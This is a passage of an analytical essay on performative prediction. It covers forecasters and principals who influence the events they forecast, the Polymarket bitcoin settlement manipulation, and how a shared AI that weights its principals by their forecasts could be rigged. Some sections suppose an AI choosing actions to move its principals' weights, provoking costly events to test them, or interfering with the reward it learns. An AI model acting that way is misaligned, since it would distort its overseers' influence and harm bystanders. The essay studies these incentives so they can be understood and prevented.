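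But that rule penalises a small error near 67% about 4,000 times as much as the same error near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that any rule with such a tight guarantee must vary its penalties in a similar way. A person would have little reason to forecast carefully where the penalties are tiny, and a program trained on these scores might not learn to forecast well there.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small for every event with a given L. The forecaster has more ways to shift her report, including some that barely change what an honest forecaster would score. If such a shift also makes the outcome easier to predict, she gains more from her influence than she loses through inaccuracy. In simulations with five outcomes and the Brier score, the best-scoring report was on average 0.10 from the resulting probabilities, measured as the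 square root of the sum of the squared errors. The simulations used randomly generated linear responses, so they do not show how large the errors would be for real events.

### Forecasters that ignore their own influence

A forecaster whose forecast affects an event's probability would still have no reason to exaggerate if she took that probability as given. Her forecast is performatively stable if no other report would improve her expected score, assuming the probability produced by the original forecast stayed the same. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points, which are forecasts that equal the probability they produce.

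Repeated retraining can reach such a forecast. Suppose a program first reports 100% red, and the baker then makes 80% of his cakes red. If the program learns only to match these results, it next reports 80%, which lowers the actual share to 70%. It then reports 70%, and each round halves the distance to 60%. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that people have to rely on inaccurate forecasts in the meantime.

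Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose removing the incentive during training. Their predictor would learn from a fixed set of data and would never be rewarded for the consequences of its forecasts. It could still predict how people would react to a forecast, but training would not favour forecasts that produced convenient reactions.

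This approach is a way to build a forecasting program, but an AI's designers cannot train a company or a state to ignore the effects of its forecasts. A large group of forecasters might come close to ignoring them without any training, because Oesterheld and colleagues found that a prediction market settles near a fixed point if each trader has little influence on it. But a shared AI may have only two principals, each with a large influence.

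Research on language models in 2026 has focused more on the retraining loop than on the incentive to exaggerate. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) relates results about stable forecasts to the retraining of language models. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) studies models whose use shapes their later training data, and notes that reaching a stable point does not show how uncertain the estimate is. Neither paper shows whether a language model rewarded for accuracy would learn to influence the events it forecasts.

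### Audits and higher thresholds

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits that penalise forecasters for misreporting. In one of its models, the event's probability drifts towards the forecast. The baker example fits this model, since the original probability is 60% and moves halfway towards whatever Alice reports. The expected audit penalty grows with the square of the distance between the report and the original probability.

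If that penalty is k/2 times the squared distance, Alice's best report under the Brier score is 60% plus 10/k percentage points, up to a maximum of 100%. She reports 70% when k is 1 and 61% when k is 10. No finite penalty makes her report exactly 60%, because the gain from a small exaggeration is proportional to its size, while the penalty is proportional to its square. Chan proved that the same failure occurs under every strictly proper score unless the original probability is 0%, 50% or 100%.

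Chan proposes paying the forecaster a flat amount and relying on the audits alone, so that the forecaster has nothing to gain from influencing the event. The equivalent for an AI's principals would be fixed priority weights with penalties for misreporting, but the principals could then no longer make the bets that the likelihood rule allows. The auditor would also need some independent knowledge of the true probability, and Chan acknowledges that an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as an accurate one.

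An honest forecast can be inaccurate in this model, because Chan defines an honest report as the probability before the forecast has any effect. In his second model, confident forecasts make events less predictable, as when voters stay at home because their candidate seems certain to win. If the candidate has a 90% chance of winning and the forecaster says so, the chance falls to about 64%. The forecast would pass an audit even though it was no longer accurate.

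A decision-maker can also compensate for exaggeration. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) consider an agent that is scored with a proper scoring rule but also benefits if its report wins approval. They show that the decision-maker can still approve exactly the right agents by requiring a higher reported probability. If approval is worth 0.01 on the Brier scale and the AI wants to approve only agents who believe success is at least 50% likely, it can set the threshold at 60%. An agent who believes 50% expects to lose exactly 0.01 by reporting 60%. Agents with lower beliefs would lose more than approval is worth, so they have no reason to exaggerate that far.

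The AI then makes the right decisions, but every agent whose true probability is between 50% and 60% reports 60%. That may be good enough for approving projects, but the likelihood rule requires the principals' actual probabilities. The AI must also know how much approval is worth to them.

### Conditioning on the channel of influence

Forecasters can also state what will happen under each possible response to their forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows when this makes a correct forecast possible.

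In a simplified Covid-19 example, officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, and distancing always works. A forecast above 50% is wrong because distancing prevents the infections, and a forecast of 50% or less is wrong because many infections are certain without distancing. No single probability is accurate, but the forecaster can say that many infections are certain without distancing and impossible with it. This conditional forecast is correct whatever the officials do.

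For this to work, the condition has to capture every route by which the forecast affects the outcome. Suppose Alice's forecast affects the cake only through how much red colouring the baker buys. The AI can then ask for the chance of red given each amount of colouring, and Alice's answer will not change those chances. This also requires that the AI can observe how much he buys and that nothing else affects both the purchase and the cake's colour. If the baker thinks about her forecast again while mixing the icing, conditioning on his purchase is not enough.

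Boeken and colleagues proved that if a designer knows only which factors influence which others, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if this separation holds. Even then, the forecaster may still score better by lying, because, as with forecasts about the AI's actions, a lie can bring about the condition under which the outcome is easiest to predict. They also found that, under general assumptions about how forecasts affect the condition, ordinary proper scores cannot guarantee correct forecasts even for the condition that occurs.

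They offer two repairs. The first applies when a decision-maker chooses the condition by acting on the forecast. The forecaster receives the decision-maker's utility plus a proper score too small to make a worse action attractive. Setting the size of that score requires knowing a minimum difference in expected utility between any two actions. Another drawback, shared with Oesterheld and Conitzer's payments in shares, is that Alice and Bob want the decision-maker to take different actions.

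The second repair penalises only the gap between the forecast and the actual probability, not the uncertainty that even a perfect forecaster would face. The AI doesn't know the actual probability, but it can estimate the squared gap from several outcomes under the same forecast and condition. With the Brier score and two independent outcomes, the estimate is the product of the forecast's errors on the two outcomes.

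Suppose the baker hears one forecast and independently colours two cakes. If Alice reports 100% red, her penalty, the product of her two errors, is 1 if both cakes are green, which has a 4% chance, and 0 otherwise, so her expected penalty is 0.04. If she reports 60%, her penalty is 0.16 for two red cakes, 0.36 for two green ones and −0.24 for one of each, which average to zero. She now does best by reporting the fixed point, 60%.

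The AI needs at least two outcomes for each condition it scores, so it cannot use this method to judge a forecast of a single war or election. The forecaster can also lie without penalty about conditions that never occur. Alice might still accept a small penalty to get more cake.

### Scoring competing forecasters jointly

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) removes the benefit of influencing the outcome by making forecasters compete. Each forecaster's score is their own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores add up to zero. If all are accurate, they all score zero, whether the outcome was easy or hard to predict.

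The same approach addresses the incentive to steer an AI towards predictable actions. In the earlier example, a forecaster claims that action A has a 5% chance of success instead of 60%, so that the AI will take B. Hudson's AI also gets forecasts from a second forecaster and judges each action by the more favourable forecast, so it still takes A if the second forecaster is honest. The first forecaster then expects to score about 0.30 worse than her rival.

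Hudson proved that with two or more forecasters, in every equilibrium of this system the AI takes the best action and all the forecasters report honestly about it. This guarantee does not require the AI to choose at random. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum scores can provide it. Honesty about the other actions is a best response, but forecasters can also tell some lies about them without losing anything.

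Competition can also correct forecasts that influence an event directly. Suppose the baker hears two forecasts of red and responds to their average, m, so that the chance of red becomes 0.3 + 0.5m. If each forecaster receives an ordinary Brier penalty, both report 70% in equilibrium and the actual chance is 65%. If each instead minimises their own penalty minus the other's, both do best to report 60%, whatever the other reports, and the actual chance is then 60%.

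These results depend on the forecasters agreeing about what determines the outcome. Suppose Alice believes the formula above, while Bob thinks the chance of red is 0.1 + 0.5m. Under the same zero-sum score, she reports 60% and he reports 20%, for an average of 40%. At that average, she believes the chance of red is 50% and he believes it is 30%, so each has exaggerated by ten points. Alice exaggerates because a higher chance of red would hurt Bob's score more than hers, and Bob has the opposite incentive.

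Principals already compete in this way under the likelihood rule, since the relative weights of any two depend on the difference between their log scores. But the rule is useful only because the principals disagree, and that disagreement gives each a reason to influence the outcome.

Hudson tested zero-sum training on neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately let the networks learn from their influence on the decision. Networks trained on an ordinary accuracy objective got better at forecasting the results of the chosen actions but worse at forecasting across all actions. Zero-sum training improved both kinds of forecast, and the decision-maker's utility kept rising after it had levelled off under ordinary training. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned to manipulate.

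In one version, Hudson randomly switched off some units in two copies of a network so that their forecasts differed slightly, and this did not make them dishonest. That suggests small disagreements may be tolerable, but the two copies had the same objective, whereas Alice and Bob have different ones and their disagreements may be large.

### Several forecasts that would all come true

Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank whose depositors react to a newspaper's forecast. If the newspaper reports a probability p of a bank run, the actual probability becomes

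$$p - 1.5\,(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9)$$

The forecast matches the resulting chance of a run at three fixed points, 10%, 60% and 90%. The expected Brier score is 0.09 at 10% and 90% but 0.24 at 60%, so a forecaster choosing among these accurate forecasts would choose 10% or 90%. If she could report anything, she would do best by reporting 100%. The actual chance would then be 94.6%, and her expected score would fall to 0.054.

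Retraining also leads to one of the extremes. A program whose first forecast is below 60% moves towards 10%, and one that starts above 60% moves towards 90%. The final forecast is accurate either way, but whoever chooses the first one may decide whether the bank survives.

Now suppose Alice has savings in the bank and Bob will make money if it fails. She recommends publishing 10%, and he recommends 90%. Either forecast would be accurate if published, so neither of them has to lie. Boeken and colleagues' second repair would give both forecasts an expected penalty of zero. The AI therefore cannot use accuracy to settle the dispute and has to decide whose interests to favour.

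*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) proposes that a forecaster report a set of probabilities chosen by a rule laid down in advance. The rule selects the smallest set that remains correct however people narrow it down and act on it. It builds the set outward from a baseline, the probability the event would have if the forecaster gave no information. For yes-or-no events, under some assumptions about how people react, the reported set can be a range from the baseline to the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach from there.

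In Heitzig's example, a forecast of a start-up's success affects how hard people work and how much investors contribute. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true. With a baseline of 40%, the smallest set includes 10% but not 80% or 90%. A broader version of the rule includes all three, but its answer runs from 10% to 90%, a range so wide that it is of little use to the founder.

The rule stops the forecaster from making the final choice, but principals could still argue about the baseline. In the start-up example, a baseline above 80% would lead towards success instead of failure. The likelihood rule also cannot use a range directly, because it needs a single probability for each observation.

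Treating publication as one of the AI's actions solves part of the problem. Suppose the baker makes a red cake 90% of the time if the AI publishes Alice's forecast of 90%, and 10% of the time if it publishes Bob's forecast of 10%. If the AI publishes Alice's forecast and then applies the likelihood rule to both forecasts, Alice expects 27 and Bob expects 3. Publishing Bob's forecast reverses these figures. Flipping a fair coin to decide which forecast to publish would be worse for both Alice and Bob than halving the cake.

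The theorem, however, uses each principal's probability of red given what the AI does, including what it publishes. Once the AI publishes Alice's forecast, both principals would honestly give red a 90% chance, so their relative weights would not change and the robot would halve the cake. Neither would gain by having their own forecast published, as long as the AI controls what the baker hears.

This does not settle the dispute over the bank, because Alice and Bob care about the run itself. The AI would have to choose what to publish using their priority weights, as it would for any other action. It would rely on their forecasts of how depositors would react to each announcement, but it could test only the forecasts about the one it made.

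## Principals who bring about the events they forecast

A principal can make its forecast come true by acting on the event. If Alice forecasts a red cake and then covers the cake in red icing, her forecast is honest and accurate, and the likelihood rule gives her more weight. Alice is steering, which means acting to change which events occur, or which ones the AI observes, in order to change the priority weights. Proper scoring rules don't prevent steering, because they reward a forecast that matches the outcome, whatever caused it. Remedies therefore have to address principals' actions rather than their reports.

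### What it is worth to change the colour

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and report a 90% and a 10% chance of red. Alice looks into the kitchen before the robot does and sees a green cake. If she leaves it alone, the odds between her weight and Bob's will be 1 to 9. If she ices it red, they will be 9 to 1. Her icing changes the ratio of their weights by a factor of 81 and gets her the whole cake instead of nothing, so she would pay up to 30 units to do it. (Figures without a named source are again original calculations.)

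If two principals report probabilities a and b for an event that would not otherwise happen, making it happen changes the ratio of the first principal's weight to the second's by a factor of a(1 − b) / [b(1 − a)]. With reports of 60% and 40%, the factor is 2.25. With 99% and 1%, it is 9,801. Larger disagreements therefore create a stronger temptation to interfere, and they also make a bet more attractive.

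Let p be the chance of red if Alice does nothing, p′ the chance if she interferes, and c her cost. Steering pays when

$$(p' - p)\,(V_{\text{red}} - V_{\text{green}}) > c$$

where V is what she gets from the robot after each colour. If she has seen a green cake, p is 0 and icing it is worth 30. If she has to decide before looking, she thinks the cake is 90% likely to be red already, so making sure of it is worth only 3. The temptation is greatest for a principal that is about to lose.

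A principal also gains nothing from extra weight unless it changes what the AI does. With reports of 60% and 40%, the robot halves the cake whatever its colour, so neither Alice nor Bob has a reason to interfere. In the run of twenty cakes with twelve red and eight green, the ratio was 6,561 to 1 in Alice's favour, and Bob would have to recolour three red cakes to overtake her. If the run had been tied at ten each, recolouring one red cake would have put him ahead by 81 to 1.

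A principal can bring about the event she forecasts without lying about her beliefs. If Alice plans from the start to ice any green cake red, her honest forecast of a red cake is 100%, and her expected Brier penalty falls from 0.09 to zero. In Critch and Russell's theorem, only the AI's actions count as interventions, so a principal's honest prior includes her own plans.

The next table shows how much Alice gains by turning a green cake red under the rules discussed so far, after honest reports of 90% and 10%. WSU is the proper Weighted-Score Update, with stake η. In the lotteries, the share is Alice's chance of getting the whole cake.

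| Rule | Her share if green | Her share if red | Value of changing the colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal weights | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Likelihood rule | 10% | 90% | 30 |
| WSU, η = 1 | 30% | 70% | 30 |
| WSU, η = 0.5 | 40% | 60% | 0 |
| Lottery with WSU shares, η = 1 | 30% | 70% | 12 |
| Lottery with event-lottery chances | 10% | 90% | 24 |

Switching from the likelihood rule to a proper score with the full stake doesn't reduce the temptation. Halving the stake removes the temptation, but also rules out the bet on the colour.

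If Bob knows what Alice is planning, he can protect himself by forecasting red too. They would then have nothing to bet on, and the robot would halve the cake. But Alice would no longer have a reason to ice it, so Bob's new forecast may be wrong. Both would be better off if they could lock the kitchen and keep the original bet.

### When both sides interfere

Bob can use green icing too. In *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007) modelled a company whose employees bet on whether a project will finish on time and can also help or hinder it. The employees start from different priors, as an AI's principals do. Each can multiply or divide the odds of success by some factor, at a cost that rises more and more steeply with the size of the change.

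Optimists bet on success and help the project, while pessimists bet on failure and hinder it. Some of their work cancels out and is wasted, but usually not all of it. If two employees are equally cautious, the one whose belief is closer to 50% makes more effort to change the outcome, because multiplying the odds by a given factor changes the probability most when it is near 50%. For example, if one thinks success has a 60% chance and the other 10%, the optimist makes more effort and the project becomes more likely to succeed. Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that the net effect is never strong enough to move the market price to the other side of 50%.

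In the cake example, the two sides are evenly matched. Suppose each can multiply the odds of their own colour by e^m, which lowers their own payoff by 1.35m². In equilibrium, both choose m = 1, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The pushes cancel, so each expects the same 27 as before, minus the 1.35 lost by pushing. Either would do worse by stopping alone. If Alice did nothing while Bob pushed, her chance of a red cake would fall from 90% to 77% by her own estimate, and she would expect 23.0 instead of 25.65.

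The model assumes that each employee ignores the effect of their own bets on the market price. That may be reasonable in a large company, but with only two principals, each would know that its report affects the other's best response.

### When forecasters decide the outcome together

Principals may also cooperate to bring about an event. *Trading On A Rigged Game*, by Chakraborty and Das, studies two people who first trade on an outcome and then vote to decide it. Each has a private signal, 0 or 1, and an honest vote repeats that signal. The outcome is the average of the two votes, so it can be 0, ½ or 1. The market price starts at ½. The first trader moves it, and the second may then move it again. A market maker pays each trader the score of their own price minus the score of the price before it. There is a known probability that the second trader doesn't trade, in which case he votes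 honestly.

If the first trader raises the price, she will want a high outcome, so she votes 1 whatever her signal. The second trader can infer this from the price. Under the log score, if she has raised the price to less than 0.8, he also votes 1 and moves the price to 1. If she has raised it above 0.8, he earns more by voting against her and moving the price to ½. At exactly 0.8, both choices earn him 0.223.

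When he is likely to trade, she sets the price at 0.8 or 0.2 and they vote the same way. Together they take as much money from the market maker as they can, and under the log score she gets about 68% of it. The final price is then perfectly accurate, but an observer cannot tell from it what either of them knew. When he is unlikely to trade, she has to predict his honest vote, so her price is her true expectation of the outcome. An observer can work out her signal from that price as long as the signal carries some information about his.

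Collusion can be an equilibrium even when the second trader is unlikely to trade. In one of Chakraborty and Das's examples, which uses the quadratic score, the first trader thinks there is a 25% chance that the second trader's signal is 0. The collusive equilibrium then holds as long as the second trader has at least about a 5% chance of trading.

Two principals sharing an AI can't collude in this way, because there is no market maker to pay them and one can gain weight only if the other loses it. If there are three principals, two can collude against the third. Suppose all three start with equal weights, two report a 90% chance of red and make it happen, and the third reports a 10% chance. The two colluders end up with 47% of the weight each, and the third with 5%.

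### Scores that do not reward harm

At a minimum, a forecaster should not profit by causing events that are bad for everyone. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, give the examples of a market that rewards terrorists for carrying out an attack and a company market that rewards employees for sabotaging a product. They call a scoring rule principal-aligned if it creates no such incentive. Their "principal" is the organisation that pays for the forecasts, which this section calls the organiser.

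To be principal-aligned, a score must reward a forecaster at least as much if the product succeeds as if it fails, whatever she has reported. Otherwise she could report honestly and then gain by sabotage. A proper score can meet this condition. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (Cai, Mahdian and colleagues, 2018) restates a standard result that any convex function of the probability of success is the expected reward for honesty under some proper score. If that function also never falls as that probability rises, the score is principal-aligned.

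The square of the probability is one such function. It corresponds to a reward of 1 if the product succeeds, minus the usual Brier penalty. A forecaster who reports a probability p then earns 2p more from success than from failure, so she never gains by sabotaging the product. She still does best by reporting honestly, since the bonus doesn't depend on what she reports.

She still gains by helping the product succeed. The organiser may welcome that, but her forecast no longer shows how the project would have gone without her. No strictly proper scoring rule can remove every reason to interfere, because such a rule gives both outcomes the same score for at most one reported probability. With the ordinary Brier score, that probability is 50%, and a forecaster who reports any other would rather see one outcome than the other.

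Principal-aligned scores are also expensive. Shi and colleagues show that with n forecasters, the organiser may have to pay on the order of n times as much as it would without this protection. This is probably because the organiser has to pay each forecaster a separate bonus. In a market where each forecaster earns their own score minus the previous forecaster's, the bonuses in the two scores cancel, and anyone who lowered the forecast gains from failure again.

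An AI cannot increase every principal's weight, because the weights add up to 1. Suppose Bob forecasts a 10% chance of a kitchen fire and Alice forecasts 1%. The ratio of Bob's weight to Alice's would be 11 times as high after a fire as it would be without one. Changing the formula so that a fire lowered Bob's weight would make it raise Alice's. If the update depends at all on whether there is a fire, one of them gains influence from a fire, and only the damage it would do to them can deter that person from starting one.

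### Bitcoin bets that moved the price of bitcoin

The best recent evidence of forecasters causing the events they bet on comes from Polymarket, an online prediction market. In February 2026, it launched a contract that pays $1 if the price of bitcoin is at least as high at the end of a five-minute period as at the start. A new period begins every five minutes, day and night. Anyone who has bet on a rise can buy bitcoin in the last few seconds to try to push the price to at least its starting level.

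In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) combined Polymarket's public trading records with trades on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. Their main sample runs from July 2025 to April 2026 and covers about 16,000 five-minute periods after the launch. Polymarket settled the bets on an average of prices across many exchanges, and Binance's price closely tracks that average.

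After the launch, net buying or selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of each period rose by about 50%. The rise was about 3.9 times as large in the 6% of periods when the bet was close to even just before the end, when trading could most easily change the outcome. About a quarter of the price movement in these close periods reversed within ten seconds after the end. Trading on real news should move the price permanently, so the reversal suggests that many of these trades were meant only to move the settlement price.

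Dai and colleagues flagged the 10% of periods in which trading at the end was most lopsided compared with what was usual for that period. In flagged periods that were nearly even, the less favoured side won 65% of the time when the late trading supported it, compared with 41% in normal periods. A side with a 90% to 100% chance of winning normally lost 1% of the time, but lost 34% of the time when the late trading went against it.

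Those last figures do not prove intent on their own, since a burst of ordinary trading can also cause an upset. The comparison with a similar fifteen-minute contract is stronger evidence, because late trading rose by only about 7% when that contract settled, the price did not move detectably, and there was no reversal. Hedging is also an unlikely explanation. Traders who had sold the contracts might buy bitcoin to protect themselves, but they would have almost nothing to protect once a bet was nearly decided, and they would probably not wait until the last few seconds.

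The researchers identified 821 accounts as likely manipulators based on their profits in the flagged periods. These accounts made $8.2 million in those periods and broke even in the rest. Retail traders lost $7.6 million and market makers lost $0.6 million. This method probably includes some accounts that were just lucky, so the number of manipulators is less certain than the change in late trading.

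On 30 July 2026, a month after the first version of the study appeared, Polymarket announced that it would settle these contracts on a price averaged over time. The change began on 7 August, and from 14 August the average covered the last 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds moved the settlement price only a sixth as far as before. The unusual late trading largely disappeared, and the pushes that remained no longer changed who won. By the same method, 921 accounts made $7.4 million from flagged periods in the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because accounts chosen for past profits tend to do worse later, but that would not explain why the late trading itself faded.

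Dai and colleagues cite earlier studies that found similar distortions outside Polymarket, in share prices and measures of stock market volatility around the times when contracts on them settled.

### Inside knowledge and false prices

Interference is easy to confuse with inside knowledge because both produce suspiciously good forecasts. If Alice peeks into the kitchen, sees a red cake and reports 100%, she has not changed the cake. Her advantage is still unfair to Bob, but she can remove it by telling him what she saw before they bet. If she instead iced the cake red herself when it would otherwise have been green, telling Bob afterwards does not undo the change.

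A principal might also manipulate another principal's forecast without affecting the event. Alice, for example, could gain by persuading Bob to forecast badly. Traders do something similar when they push a prediction market's price away from the true probability. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) placed random bets in 817 markets on the site Manifold, each large enough to move the price by five percentage points. Other traders partly corrected the prices, but some of the effect was still visible after 60 days. A false price misleads the people who rely on it, but unlike the trades in bitcoin, it doesn't by itself make the forecast come true.

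### What carries over to an AI

The bitcoin study suggests that principals will interfere mostly when an outcome is close enough for a push to decide it, and may do so even when the event seems too large for them to influence. In a typical five-minute period, people traded about 105,000 one-dollar contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of bitcoin on Binance. Although the bitcoin market was thirty times larger, manipulators could still profit because they only had to move the price slightly for a few seconds.

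We can infer little about an AI from the size of the effect. Traders win money, which they can spend on anything, while a principal wins influence over one AI's later decisions. That influence could be worth very little, or far more than $8 million if the AI runs a state's defences. Unlike traders, who are numerous and use anonymous accounts, an AI's principals are few, know each other and may have to go on working together, which should discourage some of them from manipulating events. On the other hand, a company or a state directly controls many of the events it would forecast, such as its own prices or troop movements, so it wouldn't need to bribe anyone to bring them about.

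Detection would be harder too. Polymarket settles 288 of these contracts a day, so researchers can compare thousands of similar cases. The price of bitcoin also tends to move back about ten seconds after a push. A principal that forecasts a trade war and then starts one leaves researchers a single case, with no similar cases to compare it to and no quick reversal to look for.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to update the weights only on events that no principal can influence. In the cake example, neither Alice nor Bob cares about the colour, so if they disagreed just as strongly about whether it will rain tomorrow, the robot could allocate the cake based on whether it rains, and each would still expect 27. But principals often want more influence in particular situations, such as a war they consider likely, and a bet on the weather cannot give them that. The AI would also have to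 know what each principal can influence, and the principals have reason to understate it.

Averaging over time protects against a push that is hard to sustain. If the robot judged the cake's colour from an hour of video instead of one photograph, Alice could no longer fool it by shining a red lamp for a few seconds. Red icing would still work because it lasts. Longer contracts helped in the bitcoin market for a related reason. In Dai and colleagues' model, more trading before settlement usually moves the price so far from the line that one push can't change who wins. An AI that waits for many observations before changing its decisions gets similar protection, but it has to postpone the bets the principals wanted.

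Limits on stakes make interference less profitable. Much of the evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from sites that allowed each trader only a few thousand dollars per market, while newer sites allow some traders to stake millions, according to *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026). In *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, Di, Dimitrov and He (2019) show how ordinary costs can outweigh a limited bet. In their model, two employees trade on the success of a project and decide each week how hard to work. If working hard has its own cost or reward, within a certain range, they report honestly and work exactly as they would without the market. If they are indifferent to how hard they work, the market can lead them to slack off and misreport. For an AI, the equivalent limit would be a cap on how much one event can change the weights.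 A cap protects the principals only if it also stops the event from changing an important decision. For example, Alice gains 30 by changing the colour whether her share rises by 80 percentage points or by 40.

Audits could punish interference directly, but they would have to examine what principals did, since their reports may be honest. If an audit catches Alice 20% of the time, the fine must exceed 150 units, the value of five cakes, to outweigh a gain of 30. The AI may have nothing to fine her with except her weight, and losing that would not deter her on the last cake. She would get nothing from a green cake, but if she ices it red and loses all her weight whenever she is caught, she still expects 24 units.

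## How the AI's own actions decide which principal is proved right

The AI can bring about the events its principals forecast, often more easily than they can. If it does what Alice predicted and then gives her more weight for predicting it, her gain reflects the AI's choice and not her knowledge of the world. The theorem avoids this by using forecasts of what each action would lead to. An AI that follows it exactly also has no reason to push the weights towards either principal, although it will pay for tests that show which of them is right. Fairly small departures from the theorem can give it a reason to push. (Figures without a named source are again original calculations.)

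### A park that makes its supporter look accurate

Suppose Alice wants the AI to turn a field into a park and Bob wants to keep the field. Alice starts with 51% of the weight and Bob with 49%. The AI asks each of them how likely it is that there will be a park next year. Alice says 80% and Bob says 20%. Because Alice has slightly more weight, the AI builds the park. It then applies the likelihood rule to the two forecasts, and Alice's share rises to

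$$\frac{0.51 \times 0.8}{0.51 \times 0.8 + 0.49 \times 0.2} \approx 81\%$$

If the same thing happens with a second field, she reaches 94%. Had Bob started with 51%, the AI would have kept the first field and Bob would have risen to 81%. So a two-percentage-point gap in the starting weights decides who ends up in control, even though neither has shown a better understanding of the world.

Alice's and Bob's forecasts may differ only because they disagree about what the AI will do. Suppose both think a park is 95% likely if the AI builds one and 5% likely if it doesn't. If Alice thinks the AI has an 83% chance of building and Bob thinks it has a 17% chance, their overall forecasts are about 80% and 20%. If the AI instead asks for the chance of a park given that it builds one, both say 95%, so Alice stays at 51% when the park opens.

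The "do" in the theorem has this effect because it means principals get no credit for guessing the AI's actions. Critch and Russell also assume that the principals know the AI's policy, in which case Alice and Bob would both have expected the park. The "do" still protects Bob if that assumption fails.

Once the principals agree about what would happen if the AI built, the AI learns nothing from building about which of them to trust. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result, that forecasting programs face a trade-off between changing the world through their predictions and learning from it.

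A loop like this can also start without anyone constructing it. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment in which 201 people made the same choice in five rounds and learned after each round what an AI had predicted. The predictor stayed the same, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people's choices moved towards its predictions. If those predictions had come from one of an AI's principals, that principal would have seemed to get better at forecasting.

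### Missing and false causal models

To use the "do", the AI needs a causal model from each principal, which gives the probabilities of what would follow from every action the AI might take. It cannot work these out from overall forecasts, because different causal models can produce the same forecasts. Suppose Alice and Bob are both sure that the AI will build, but Bob thinks the contractor will probably fail. They could again say 80% and 20%, but this time the likelihood rule should raise Alice's share to 81%, because she understood the contractor better.

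A causal model can also leave out a link. Suppose the AI only advises a city council, which nearly always takes its advice. Alice and Bob both believe that the council decides independently, so Alice puts the chance of a park at 80% and Bob puts it at 20%, whatever the AI recommends. The AI recommends the park because Alice has slightly more weight, the council agrees, and her share of the weight rises to 81% again. Conditioning the forecasts on the AI's advice doesn't prevent this, because neither forecast depends on that advice. If Alice knew that the council nearly always follows the AI and Bob didn't, she would have a reason to keep it from him.

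Bob could also misreport his causal model, claiming that the park has only a 20% chance of opening and that he will be left with a building site if it doesn't open. If the AI builds the park anyway and it opens, his share falls to 17%. But if the claim persuades the AI to keep the field, the claim goes untested, as Alice's false warning about the kitchen fire did.

### Why the expected weights never change

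So far the AI has moved the weights by accident. It might also move them on purpose, by choosing actions that make one principal's forecasts come true, but under the theorem it gains nothing by doing so. This is because it plans for the mixture problem, in which a hidden coin decides which principal's beliefs describe the world, and the weights are its probabilities for how the coin landed.

Suppose the AI is considering some action. Let P_1(o) and P_2(o) be the probabilities that the two principals give to outcome o if it takes that action. The AI's own probability for o is the weighted average m(o) = w_1 P_1(o) + w_2 P_2(o), and principal 1's share after o is w_1 P_1(o) / m(o). The share that the AI expects principal 1 to have afterwards is therefore

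$$\sum_o m(o)\,\frac{w_1 P_1(o)}{m(o)} \;=\; w_1 \sum_o P_1(o) \;=\; w_1$$

This is true of every action, so none of them favours either principal on average. In the cake example, the robot gives red a 50% chance. It expects Alice's share to be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, the same as her starting share.

The AI can still pick a test that Alice will probably pass. Suppose she is certain that a clue will come out red, while Bob gives red a 50% chance. The AI then gives red a 75% chance, and that result would raise her share to two-thirds. But there is a 25% chance of green, which would leave her with nothing, so her average share is still one half.

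Alice and Bob each calculate with their own beliefs instead of the mixture, so each expects to end up with 82% of the weight. Each principal expects to gain weight from any test on which the two disagree, and neither expects to lose weight from any other test. Both therefore welcome tests, while the AI expects no change in the weights on average.

The proper updates that reward honest reports do not keep this balance. Suppose Alice has 70% of the weight and the AI treats that as its probability that she is right. It then gives red a 66% chance. Under the Weighted-Score Update with η = 1, her share would be 86.8% after a red cake and 53.2% after a green one. Her expected share is therefore 75.4%. The principal in the lead gains on average, so the AI helps her if it chooses to look.

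### What the AI would pay for a test

An AI that doesn't care which principal wins can still have a strong reason to find out who is right. Suppose the kitchen is dark. If the robot leaves the light off, it halves the cake and each principal gets 20 units of utility. If it turns the light on, it can carry out the bet, and each principal expects 27. The robot would therefore give up as much as 7 units of each principal's utility to learn the colour, even though neither principal cares about it.

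A second, independent clue with the same disagreement adds only 0.9. A test on which the principals say 60% and 40% is worth nothing, because the robot would halve the cake whatever the result. So the AI most values tests where the principals disagree enough to change its decision.

Both principals approve of this spending in advance, but it can leave them much worse off in total. If the light lowers each principal's utility by 6, each still expects 21, which is better than the 20 they would get by halving the cake in the dark. But only one of them gets the cake, which is worth 30, so their combined utility is 30 − 12 = 18, compared with 40 if they had halved it.

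The same reasoning could lead a shared AI to run an expensive experiment, or even provoke an event, just to find out which principal is right. The AI wouldn't be rigging the outcome, because it is indifferent to the result. But its objective includes only the principals' utilities, so it would count harm to anyone else only if a principal cared about them.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

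Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give a general account of when an agent gains by interfering with what it learns. Their agent acts while it is still learning its reward function, the formula that scores how well it has done. The candidate reward functions correspond to the principals' utilities, and the probabilities the agent gives them correspond to priority weights.

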